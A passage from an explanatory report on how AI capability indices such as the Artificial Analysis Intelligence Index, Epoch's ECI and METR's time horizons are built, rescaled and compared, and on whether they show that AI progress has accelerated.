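| 5 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 5.4 |

For three years the average rises by 10 to 11 points a year, because scores on the hard test start rising quickly just as scores on the medium one level off. The index has no harder test to follow these, so the gain falls to 5.4 points in the fifth year and would be 2.5 in the sixth, although ability grows as fast as before.

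The line is straight only if the difficulties are close enough together. With difficulties of −6, 0 and +6, the yearly gain would vary between about 3 and 8 points, so gaps between tests make gains uneven, just as gaps between items do.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis publishes a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. Version 5, from October 2026, combines nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category makes up 25 per cent of the score.

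| Category | Benchmark | Content | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office projects that span several simulated weeks | 15 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows | 5 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes good enough for a project to accept | 15 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a computer's command line | 10 |
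| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15 |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research problems in physics | 10 |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge (10 for accuracy, 5 for avoiding false answers) | 15 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 10 |

A gain on one benchmark raises the index by the gain times that benchmark's weight. A 20-point gain, like the one Claude Fable 5.2 made on AutomationBench, adds 1 point to the index at a weight of 5 per cent and 3 points at a weight of 15 per cent. The weights are a judgement about which kinds of work matter, and data cannot show that they are correct.

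In an average, high scores in one area can also offset low scores in another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answers more often than Opus 4.8 when uncertain, which raised its rate of false answers by 14 percentage points to 50 per cent. Avoiding false answers counted for 4 per cent of the version of the index then in use, so this change lowered Opus 5's total by less than 0.6 points. Its total still rose from 56 to 61.

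Several of the nine benchmarks use all-or-nothing scoring. On FrontierCode, a code change that fails any essential check scores zero, and AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the model breaks one of its safety conditions. Any jumps these rules produce also appear in the index, though the weights make them smaller.

### How new tests restart the scale

When models score near the maximum on the tests in an average, the publisher has to add harder tests. In the invented example, suppose the publisher replaces the easy test with one of difficulty +6 when the model's ability is 3. The model now scores 95, 50 and 5 per cent on the three tests, so its average immediately drops from 82 to 50. Over the next two years, the average rises to 61 and then 71, as it did the first time.

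When Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in January 2026, the top score on its index fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. In June, Claude Fable 5's score fell within days from 64.9 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance*) to 60, after Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed a saturated one and changed the weights.

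| Date | Version | Top score | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2026 | 3 | 73 | – |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | 50 | New tests |
| Early June 2026 | 4.0 | 65 | New leader, Claude Fable 5 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 4.1 | 60 | New tests and weights, same leader |
| July 2026 | 4.1 | 61 | New leader, Claude Opus 5 |
| August 2026 | 4.1.1 | 63 | Better grading, same leader |
| October 2026 | 5.0 | 58 | New tests, and a new leader, Claude Opus 5.5 |

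Someone who plotted the top scores as a single series would conclude that the best models got worse during 2026. Even the slight rise in August came from Artificial Analysis's switch to more reliable graders, not from a new model.

When an index moves to a new version, the gaps between models may change less than their scores, but not always. In June, GPT-5.5 fell from about 60 to 55 but stayed about 5 points behind Fable 5. In October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from 3 to 12 points, according to IT之家. Tests with private questions or hidden answers made up 60 per cent of the index's weight for the first time, and IT之家 concludes that this change removed points that models had gained by training on public questions.

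Contamination may well be part of the explanation, but harder tests would also widen the gap. In the invented example, two models with abilities of 5 and 6 are 2.5 points apart on the original tests, but 11 points apart if the difficulty of all three tests rises by 6.

Figures from IT之家 also suggest a cause other than contamination. The range of Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores across its effort levels grew from 20 points on the old tests to 29 on the new ones. All the levels use the same trained model, so any memorised answers are available at every level. Memorising a given share of the answers shrinks the range by that share, so about 31 per cent of the old tests' answers would have to have been memorised to explain the whole change. Longer or harder tasks, which reward extra effort, are a more likely reason for much of it.

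A publisher can join two versions of an index by running the same models on both and adding the difference in scores to every score on the new version. In the invented example, adding 32 points extends the old line to 93 at an ability of 4 and 103 at an ability of 5. The line stays nearly straight but passes 100, so the index is no longer a percentage.

### Ratings from pairwise comparison

Ratings avoid the upper limit by comparing models with each other. In the Elo system, the expected chance that model A beats model B is

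P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. This is the logistic curve again, with an opponent in place of a test. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of comparisons, however good the two models are.

The judges may be people or other models. On Arena, a public website, users choose between answers without knowing which models wrote them. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 led all three of Arena's main rankings, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*.

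Ratings can still plateau if the requests are too easy. Suppose a new model wins 80 per cent of comparisons with another model on hard requests, but both handle easy requests so well that judges choose at random. If nine tenths of the requests are easy, the new model wins 53 per cent overall. Its rating lead is 21 points, compared with 241 on the hard requests alone.

Only differences between ratings have a meaning, so the publisher has to fix one model's rating. In AA-Briefcase, where panels of models act as judges, Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000. To use the ratings in its index, it converts them with

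component score = (rating − 500) / 2000,

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort therefore scores 25 per cent, and another 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the index. This brings back an upper limit, at a rating of 2,500, though Artificial Analysis may move the limits as models improve. It also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, since later comparisons would otherwise keep changing old scores.

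A change in the test procedure can alter ratings as well as percentages. In early June, Fable 5 was rated 1,932 and Opus 4.8 was rated 1,890 on GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from many professions. On a revised version later that month, they were rated 1,818 and 1,638. Fable 5's lead grew from 42 to 180 points, and its expected win rate against Opus 4.8 rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Artificial Analysis had also moved the reference point, but that shifts all ratings equally, so the wider lead must come from the other revisions or from chance. Those revisions included new judges, better software and a limit of 250 turns instead of 100.

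### Fitting one scale to many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of the method Ho and colleagues published in 2025. They estimated every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using the logistic formula from the section on S-curves. They used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Benchmarks can be compared through models that were run on more than one of them. Suppose a model scores 73 per cent on one benchmark and 27 per cent on another, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The model's ability is then 1 unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the second's, so the second benchmark is 2 units harder. If another model was run only on the second benchmark and scored 50 per cent, the formula predicts that it would score 88 per cent on the first. With enough overlaps, the index can place a model from 2023 and one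 from 2025 on the same scale even if they were never run on the same benchmark.

Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so the researchers looked for the values that fit best overall:

1. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because these provide too few links.
2. They set all abilities and difficulties to 0 and all slopes to 1 as a starting point.
3. A program calculated the score that the formula predicts for each pair of model and benchmark in the data, and squared the difference from the actual score. It then adjusted all the values to make the sum of these squares as small as possible. A penalty with a strength of 0.1 discouraged extreme values.
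4. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The last step is necessary because many sets of values fit equally well. The formula doesn't set the size of a unit, and adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction. The whole calculation takes a few seconds.

On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If the three tests in the invented example were part of such a fit, the estimated ability would keep rising by one unit a year after the average had begun to flatten. But near the top of the hardest test, another unit of ability changes the scores by less than their noise. The fitted estimate then becomes very uncertain, while an average appears to plateau even though ability is still rising.

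Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's time horizons. Models' ability scores on the scale accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same check was 62 per cent. FrontierMath reached 97 per cent, but with only about ten models. The comparison suggests that combining tests adds information, although the scale scores and time horizons would rise together in any period when models were improving.

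### The current ECI

The current Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI linearly rescales the fitted values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and a single score means nothing by itself. Epoch AI treats equal differences in score as equal gains, whether at 100 or at 140, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes this interpretation.

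Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI but about 35 on WeirdML. A rapid rise on ARC-AGI may therefore reflect the same gain in ability as a slow one on WeirdML. The fit accounts for this difference, but a plain average would not.

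Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model's ability instead of a single best one. Epoch AI publishes the average of those values with a 90 per cent interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their scores are fixed to define the scale.

The new method also treats scores near 0 and 100 per cent differently, because converting scores to log-odds stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.04, while a rise from 98 to 99 per cent adds 0.70, about 18 times as much. If an index just averaged log-odds, five more correct answers on a 500-item test, enough to move a model from 98 to 99 per cent, would count as much as a rise from 50 to 67 per cent on another test. A perfect score would count as infinite. A few lucky guesses or errors in the answer key could then decide a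 model's rank.

Least squares has nearly the opposite problem. It measures errors in percentage points, and near the top of the scale a large change in ability moves the score by only a fraction of a point. If the benchmarks' slopes are equal, a score of 98 per cent therefore has less than a hundredth of the influence on the estimated ability that a score of 50 per cent has.

The Bayesian method lies between these extremes. It assumes that the typical error in a score is

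typical error = 2s · √(μ(1 − μ)),

where μ is the predicted score and s is the benchmark's own level of noise, which the method estimates from the data. With an s of 10 points, the typical error is 10 points at a predicted score of 50 per cent but 2.8 points at 98 per cent. A score of 98 per cent then has about a fifth of the influence of one at 50 per cent, or about a tenth if s is 5 points. Epoch AI also changes any score below 0.1 per cent or above 99.9 per cent to those limits, so a perfect score no longer implies infinite ability.

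Faulty items remain a problem because the formula has no term for a score ceiling. Suppose a model would score 99 per cent on a sound test, but faulty items limit its score to 92. On a test with a slope of 1, the log-odds of its score are 2.4 instead of 4.6, so the formula underestimates its ability by 2.2 units. Other benchmarks in the fit can correct some of this error if the model's scores on them are not also near a ceiling.

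### Missing scores and new tests

A plain average doesn't compare models fairly when they have taken different tests. In the three-test example, a model with an ability of 1 averages 86 per cent on the easy and medium tests. If nobody has run it on the hard test, it appears to beat a model with an ability of 3, which averages 82 per cent on all three. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by running the tests itself, but one full run of Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940 in June 2026.

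A fitted index can rate models that lack scores on some tests, because it also estimates how hard each test is. Ho and colleagues had scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. But the method treats the available scores as a fair sample of what a model can do, and companies choose which results to publish. Suppose each test on its own typically misplaces a model by 5 ECI points in either direction. A company that ran six tests and published only the four most flattering results would raise its model's estimate by about 2.4 points on average. Epoch AI reduces this bias by adding results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not they are flattering.

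New tests on which every model scores near zero cause a different problem. Their scores barely help to rank the models, and their difficulty is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated it for the newest benchmarks (see the section on S-curves). If the estimate is 5 and the true difficulty is 4, then judging by that test alone, the first model to score 50 per cent seems one unit more able than it is. As more models do well, new fits lower the difficulty estimate, and the earlier model's value drops. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly with each new fit, even for models whose own data have not changed.

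To limit such errors, Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count. The rule also makes the index depend on a steady supply of harder tests, because a model that scored above 90 per cent on nearly everything would not qualify.

The choice of tests influences a fitted index too, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would practically double its weight, although the questions and answers stay the same. Similarly, a collection with many similar mathematics tests favours models that are good at mathematics. Data on individual questions would solve the splitting problem, but many benchmarks do not publish them. The ECI leaves out tests that produce ratings because it needs scores between 0 and 1.

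Artificial Analysis now publishes both kinds of index. Its weighted average shows which current model is best on current tests. Together with version 5, the company released the Progress Index, which shows how models have changed over the years by using item response theory to put those released since November 2022 on one scale. Its design draws on the ECI, according to IT之家.

### Models that one number undervalues

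A single overall score can hide large differences between categories. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The overall score would be of little use to a company that needs help with office work.

The ECI has the same limitation, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. To partly address this, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had a general ECI of 159 and Fable 5 had 161, but both scored 161 in software engineering.

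Artificial Analysis offers indices for six fields, including law and medicine. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that each index weights skills by how often they appear in the field's real tasks. The finance index, for example, gives 30 per cent of its weight to carrying out multi-step work and 25 per cent to business knowledge. When these indices came out, Fable 5 led all six, so the choice of weights did not affect which model ranked first. The order of the other models varied considerably from field to field.

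### Diverse tests and stable rankings

A broad set of tests makes an index more representative, but its rankings then depend more on how it combines the results. Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied this trade-off in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. Some composite benchmarks use only the order of models on each test and rank each model by how often it outscores another. Adding a new model to such a benchmark can change the order of the models already ranked.

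One example scores models A, B and C on nine tests, then adds model D. Adding D doesn't change the order of the other three on any test.

| Number of tests | Order before D joins | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D joins, A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. D loses to B on all nine tests but to A on only six. B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, although neither one's test scores have changed.

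This follows from a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. With three or more models, a method that uses only rankings cannot meet three conditions for every possible set of rankings: no single test decides the whole result, a model that beats another on every test ranks above it, and the order of two models does not depend on which others are included. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) suggests dropping the requirement that the method work for every possible set, since the three conditions can all hold if the tests' rankings follow certain patterns. Real benchmarks tend to agree, and Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, but agreement alone does not guarantee such a pattern.

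Averages avoid this problem, since adding a new model does not change the other models' averages, but they are sensitive to how widely scores are spread on each test. Suppose model A scores 90 per cent in coding and 50 in mathematics, while model B scores 70 and 68. A leads by one point on average. If random answers replace the correct ones in the answer key for half the coding questions, A is still better at coding, but its lead there shrinks from 20 points to 10, and B leads by 4 points on average.

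Zhang and Hardt took seven composite benchmarks that average scores and searched for the random replacements that would change each ranking most. They measured each benchmark's diversity from 0, where all tests rank models alike, to 1, where the rankings look random. SuperGLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and they could reverse the order of 12 per cent of model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and they could reverse 54 per cent. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity to the replacements was 0.96.

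That figure overstates how unstable rankings are in practice. It includes two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tests and one with random scores, which strengthen the trend because they lie at opposite ends of it. The search could also randomise up to 99 per cent of a test's answers, which nearly removes the test. But even when at least half of the answers on every test stayed intact, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could move by about 45 places out of 100.

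In July 2026, the Intelligence Index ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 61 points, Fable 5 second with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol third with 59. The ECI ranked the same three models in reverse order. When leads are this small, a different choice of tests or weights can change which company is in front.

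## Whether an index can show that progress has sped up

An index can show that progress has sped up only if it gets the size of each step right, as well as the order of the models. Since September 2024, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. That month OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Among non-reasoning models, the highest score rose by 6 points a year.

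### The case for acceleration

The latest record is well above that trend. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the previous leader. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June, and at 14 points a year the best score would have reached about 168 by November. The actual gain since June was about twice the gain expected at that rate. But five months is a short period, and a single strong release can temporarily lift the record above its trend.

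In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested for a speed-up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each.

| Curve | Kind of progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant speed |
| Two separate lines | One speed for non-reasoning models, another for reasoning models |
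| Line with at most one bend | One change of speed, at a date estimated from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | Acceleration at a rate estimated from the data |
| Exponential | Speed that multiplies by a constant factor each year |
| Hyperbola | Speed that becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can always follow past scores more closely than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error on later models, then added one more observation and repeated. The main criterion was the error over the following six months.

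Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well, so the data do not determine a precise growth rate. Epoch AI chose its curves after reasoning models had appeared, which gives the two-line version an advantage that testing on later data cannot remove.

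On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change in pace. The three measures on which progress did speed up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers.

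Epoch AI's scores also suggest that progress sped up among non-reasoning models as well as reasoning models. The highest score for a non-reasoning model rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, or about 3 points a year, and then to 137.6 by February 2025, or about 11 points a year. Companies may have used reasoning models to help train the later non-reasoning models, or some other change may have affected both kinds of model. The early rate is very uncertain, because the 90 per cent interval for GPT-4, the first of these non-reasoning models, runs from 121 to 130.

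### Why one chart is straight and the other curves upwards

The ECI's chart looks fairly straight, while time horizons grow exponentially. To estimate a horizon, METR uses about 230 tasks and measures or estimates how long each takes a person. METR explains that a model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results against the logarithm of task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent success.

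Ho and colleagues compared METR's horizons with their own ability scores, C, and found that this formula fitted well:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The table applies it to four equally spaced abilities. The lowest is their estimate for GPT-4 and the highest is their estimate for GPT-5.

| Ability | Horizon from the formula | Gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 4 minutes | – |
| 1.95 | 14 minutes | 10 |
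| 2.30 | 50 minutes | 36 |
| 2.65 | 3 hours | 131 |

Each step up in ability multiplies the horizon by 3.6. When ability grows steadily, the chart of ability therefore shows a straight line and the chart of the horizon shows an ever steeper curve, although both describe the same models.

The speeds agree too. On today's ECI, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart, so the horizon doubles roughly every 4.3 points. At 14 points a year, it doubles every 3.7 months, and at 6 points a year, every 8.5 months. This conversion is rough because Epoch AI has since changed its fitting method. According to Metavert, METR's current estimate for models released since 2023 is a doubling every 129 days, or just over four months.

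A chart gives the right impression of speed if equal distances on its vertical axis stand for equal gains in ability. Such a scale is called an interval scale. Celsius is an example, since one degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. If hours of time horizon were an interval scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 hours, to Opus 4.6, at 12, would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. On the ECI, the same step is 5 points, from 150 to 155.

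### Lewis's objection

The researcher Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that neither measure is an interval scale of ability. Lewis suggests that time horizons may grow exponentially because of how long tasks take people. If the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, a model that improves steadily will show exponential growth when its tasks are measured in human hours.

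Any claim about the speed of progress requires an interval scale, on which every unit stands for the same amount of ability. If a unit near the top of the ECI stands for less ability than a unit further down, steady progress will look like acceleration.

Lewis then argues that the ECI's intervals depend on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. Under that assumption, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores equally well and would give different intervals. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve usually affects only the details. Even replacing every ECI score with the model's rank produces a similar chart, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97.

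The more serious assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Without it, the fit cannot distinguish a rise in scores due to more capable models from one due to tests that are more sensitive to small differences. If the shapes vary freely, the scores establish only the order of the models.

Lewis next assumes that benchmark makers design new tests around current models, because a useful test has to separate the best models of the day. The many tests released from 2024 on were mostly about mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis found that these tests have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones on average, or about twice as steep without the fit's penalty on extreme slopes. Reasoning models and steeper tests arrived at about the same time, so part of the bend in the index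 may come from the change in tests rather than from faster progress.

Steeper tests alone do not cause a bend, because the fit divides each gain in log-odds by the test's slope. A false bend appears if the fit underestimates how much steeper the new tests are. Suppose they are twice as steep as the old ones, but the penalty reduces the estimate to 1.5. The fit then makes every later gain a third too large, and the true pace is 10.5 points a year instead of 14, still well above the 6 before the bend. For the bend to disappear, the new tests would have to be about 3.5 times as steep as the old ones. This rough calculation assumes that old tests measured all the progress before the bend and new tests all the progress after it.

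The change in subject matter could add to the distortion. Suppose reasoning and knowledge both improve by one unit a year until reasoning speeds up to three. An index that weights them equally goes from rising one unit a year to rising two. If new tests depend 80 per cent on reasoning, the index goes from one to 2.6. The new tests exaggerate the acceleration, but in this example the index would have kept rising by one unit a year if neither skill had sped up. How much "general" ability accelerated depends on the weights, and there is no neutral way to choose them.

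Epoch AI's two trends also barely overlap on the scale. The best non-reasoning models rose from 126 to 138, and the best reasoning models rose from 137 to 162. A change in the size of the units near 137 would therefore look just like a change in speed. If both groups had climbed through the same range, uneven units would have affected them equally, and their speeds could have been compared safely.

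### The join in METR's task set

Lewis makes a similar argument about time horizons, which also show a bend in 2024. METR's suite combines very short software actions (SWAA) with longer tasks (HCAST). The short actions make up roughly the easiest quarter of the suite, and the share of tasks that the best models solve began to rise faster once it passed about 25 per cent.

The longer tasks may separate models more sharply because each task is a chain of short steps, so small differences in the success rate per step compound. A model that improves at a constant rate would therefore gain points faster once it moved on to the longer set.

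This would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR counted every short task as a success. The short tasks fit a gentle slope and the long tasks a steep one, so a single curve fitted to both has a slope in between. Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

The join explains a bend in the raw score better than a bend in the horizon, because the horizon is measured in human working time, which is external to the test. If a model completes half of the tasks that take people an hour, its horizon is about an hour, regardless of the curve's slope. A poor fit can shift the horizons of individual models, but it would have to shift early and late models in a particular pattern to make doubling times appear to shorten from seven months to four. It is unclear whether going from one minute to four minutes is as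 large a gain in ability as going from one hour to four hours. The choice of tasks also matters, and METR acknowledges that updating the suite slightly changed the quantity it estimates.

### How far the replies answer the objection

Epoch AI repeated its analysis with four selections of the data: only models that set a record, only the main numbered releases from three large developers, the best score on each day, and a line drawn between successive records. The main conclusions held each time. This is good evidence that the apparent speed-up is not just an effect of more frequent releases, but all four versions use the same tests, so they do not address whether the index's scale has changed.

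The agreement between three measures is stronger evidence, though they are not independent. The mathematics index and the ECI both use FrontierMath, and all three measures use logistic curves. Lewis also points out that the mathematics index contains only one test from before 2024, MATH Level 5, whose slope is 30 to 40 per cent lower than those of the harder tests that came later. If so, the index has the same fault as the ECI.

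WeirdML cannot show whether Lewis's or Epoch AI's explanation is right, because both could account for a straight line. Lewis would expect one because WeirdML is a single test with a gentle slope and does not join old tests to new ones. Epoch AI would also expect one if companies had not trained their models for that kind of task.

Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which progress sped up by a known amount and checked that their method detected it. This is evidence that missing scores and noise need not hide an acceleration. But artificial scores that follow the logistic formula cannot test whether real benchmarks follow it. A better test of Lewis's argument would simulate steady progress on benchmarks whose curves change shape over the years, then count how often the method falsely detects a speed-up.

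Evidence from outside the indices does not depend on the assumed curve. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, which is strong evidence of progress. But the comparison covers only two dates, so it gives one rate of change, and showing acceleration requires at least two. OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Use can grow quickly because agents have improved, but also because colleagues copy each other's habits or the company allows more spending.

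Revenue data cover a longer period. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. Much of this rise in the growth rate may come from the changing mix of companies, since OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with 80 per cent of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with 20 per cent and grows tenfold, total revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company's growth has sped up.

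The slow growth of OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on its own research tasks suggests that progress has not sped up. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

The replies therefore make it unlikely that the 2024 speed-up is entirely an artefact, at least in mathematics and programming, but they do not establish its size. The two- to threefold figure is measured in ECI points, and the speed-up in ability could be considerably smaller or larger.

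### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest claim that progress has sped up more recently comes from inside a developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR judges overall that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate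 of 1.7, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes the company's unreleased models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI makes them around 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

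Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. Researchers at both organizations are unsure how to interpret much of what was removed.

The table gives a rough comparison based on Epoch AI's public scores. It shows the average yearly gain in ECI points from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). The last column uses the best model from any company on the same dates.

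| Period | Anthropic's best model | Best model from any company |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 | 15 |
| September 2025 to November 2026 | 24 | 22 |
| Later speed divided by earlier speed | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Progress in Anthropic's released models therefore sped up by about as much as METR found. The frontier as a whole sped up less, because some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. Anthropic was 3 points behind GPT-5 at the start of the second period and had taken the lead by the end. The comparison depends heavily on the three dates chosen, and the score for Fable 5.2 comes from a later fit of the index than the other scores.

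Lewis's objection applies here too, since Anthropic's models ranged from 127 to 147 in the first period and from 147 to 174 in the second. But the coincidence of 2024 cannot explain a second acceleration in late 2025. The index's scale would have to have shifted again, perhaps because the newest tests resemble the work that companies now train for. METR itself warns that the index consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

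### Less precision for the best models

Measurements are least precise for the models that matter most to a claim about recent acceleration. Lee reports that METR's 95 per cent interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which is almost four doublings, or 16 months of progress at 129 days per doubling. The model could therefore be well behind the trend or far ahead of it. Metavert notes that METR first put the central estimate at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 12 after correcting a mistake in its fitting.

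The interval is so wide because the suite has few long tasks. METR's January 2026 version contains 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. If a model completed half of 31 tasks that each take 12 hours, the 95 per cent margin on its success rate would be about 18 points either way. Because the success rate falls only gradually with task length, a difference of 18 points moves the horizon by a factor of 3.4, which gives a range from 3.5 to 41 hours. The real interval extends further up than down because the suite has many shorter tasks but hardly any longer ones to limit how high the horizon can be.

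Errors in the recorded human times affect the trend less than they affect any single horizon. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results without that assumption. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, because an error that affects all tasks by the same factor does not change the growth rate. But if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

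The ECI is more precise, but its intervals also widen towards the top. The 90 per cent interval is 3.2 points wide for o3, which scores 147, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which scores 162. At 14 points a year, the first width equals less than three months of progress and the second more than five. The difference is partly because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150, which keeps the intervals of models near it narrow. The intervals are also calculated on the assumption that the logistic formula is correct, so they don't reflect the doubt that Lewis raises.

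This limits how soon the index can reveal a change. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best model would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, which is about the margin of error for Fable 5's estimated score. After six months it would be 7 points above, and the change would be much harder to mistake for noise.

METR tried to extend the time-horizon scale in its update of 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks can supply the missing upper limit, but timing people on them is slow and expensive, and the lengths of the new ones are estimates. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but their scores depend on judges who may disagree. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said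 that a fuller understanding would take much more work.
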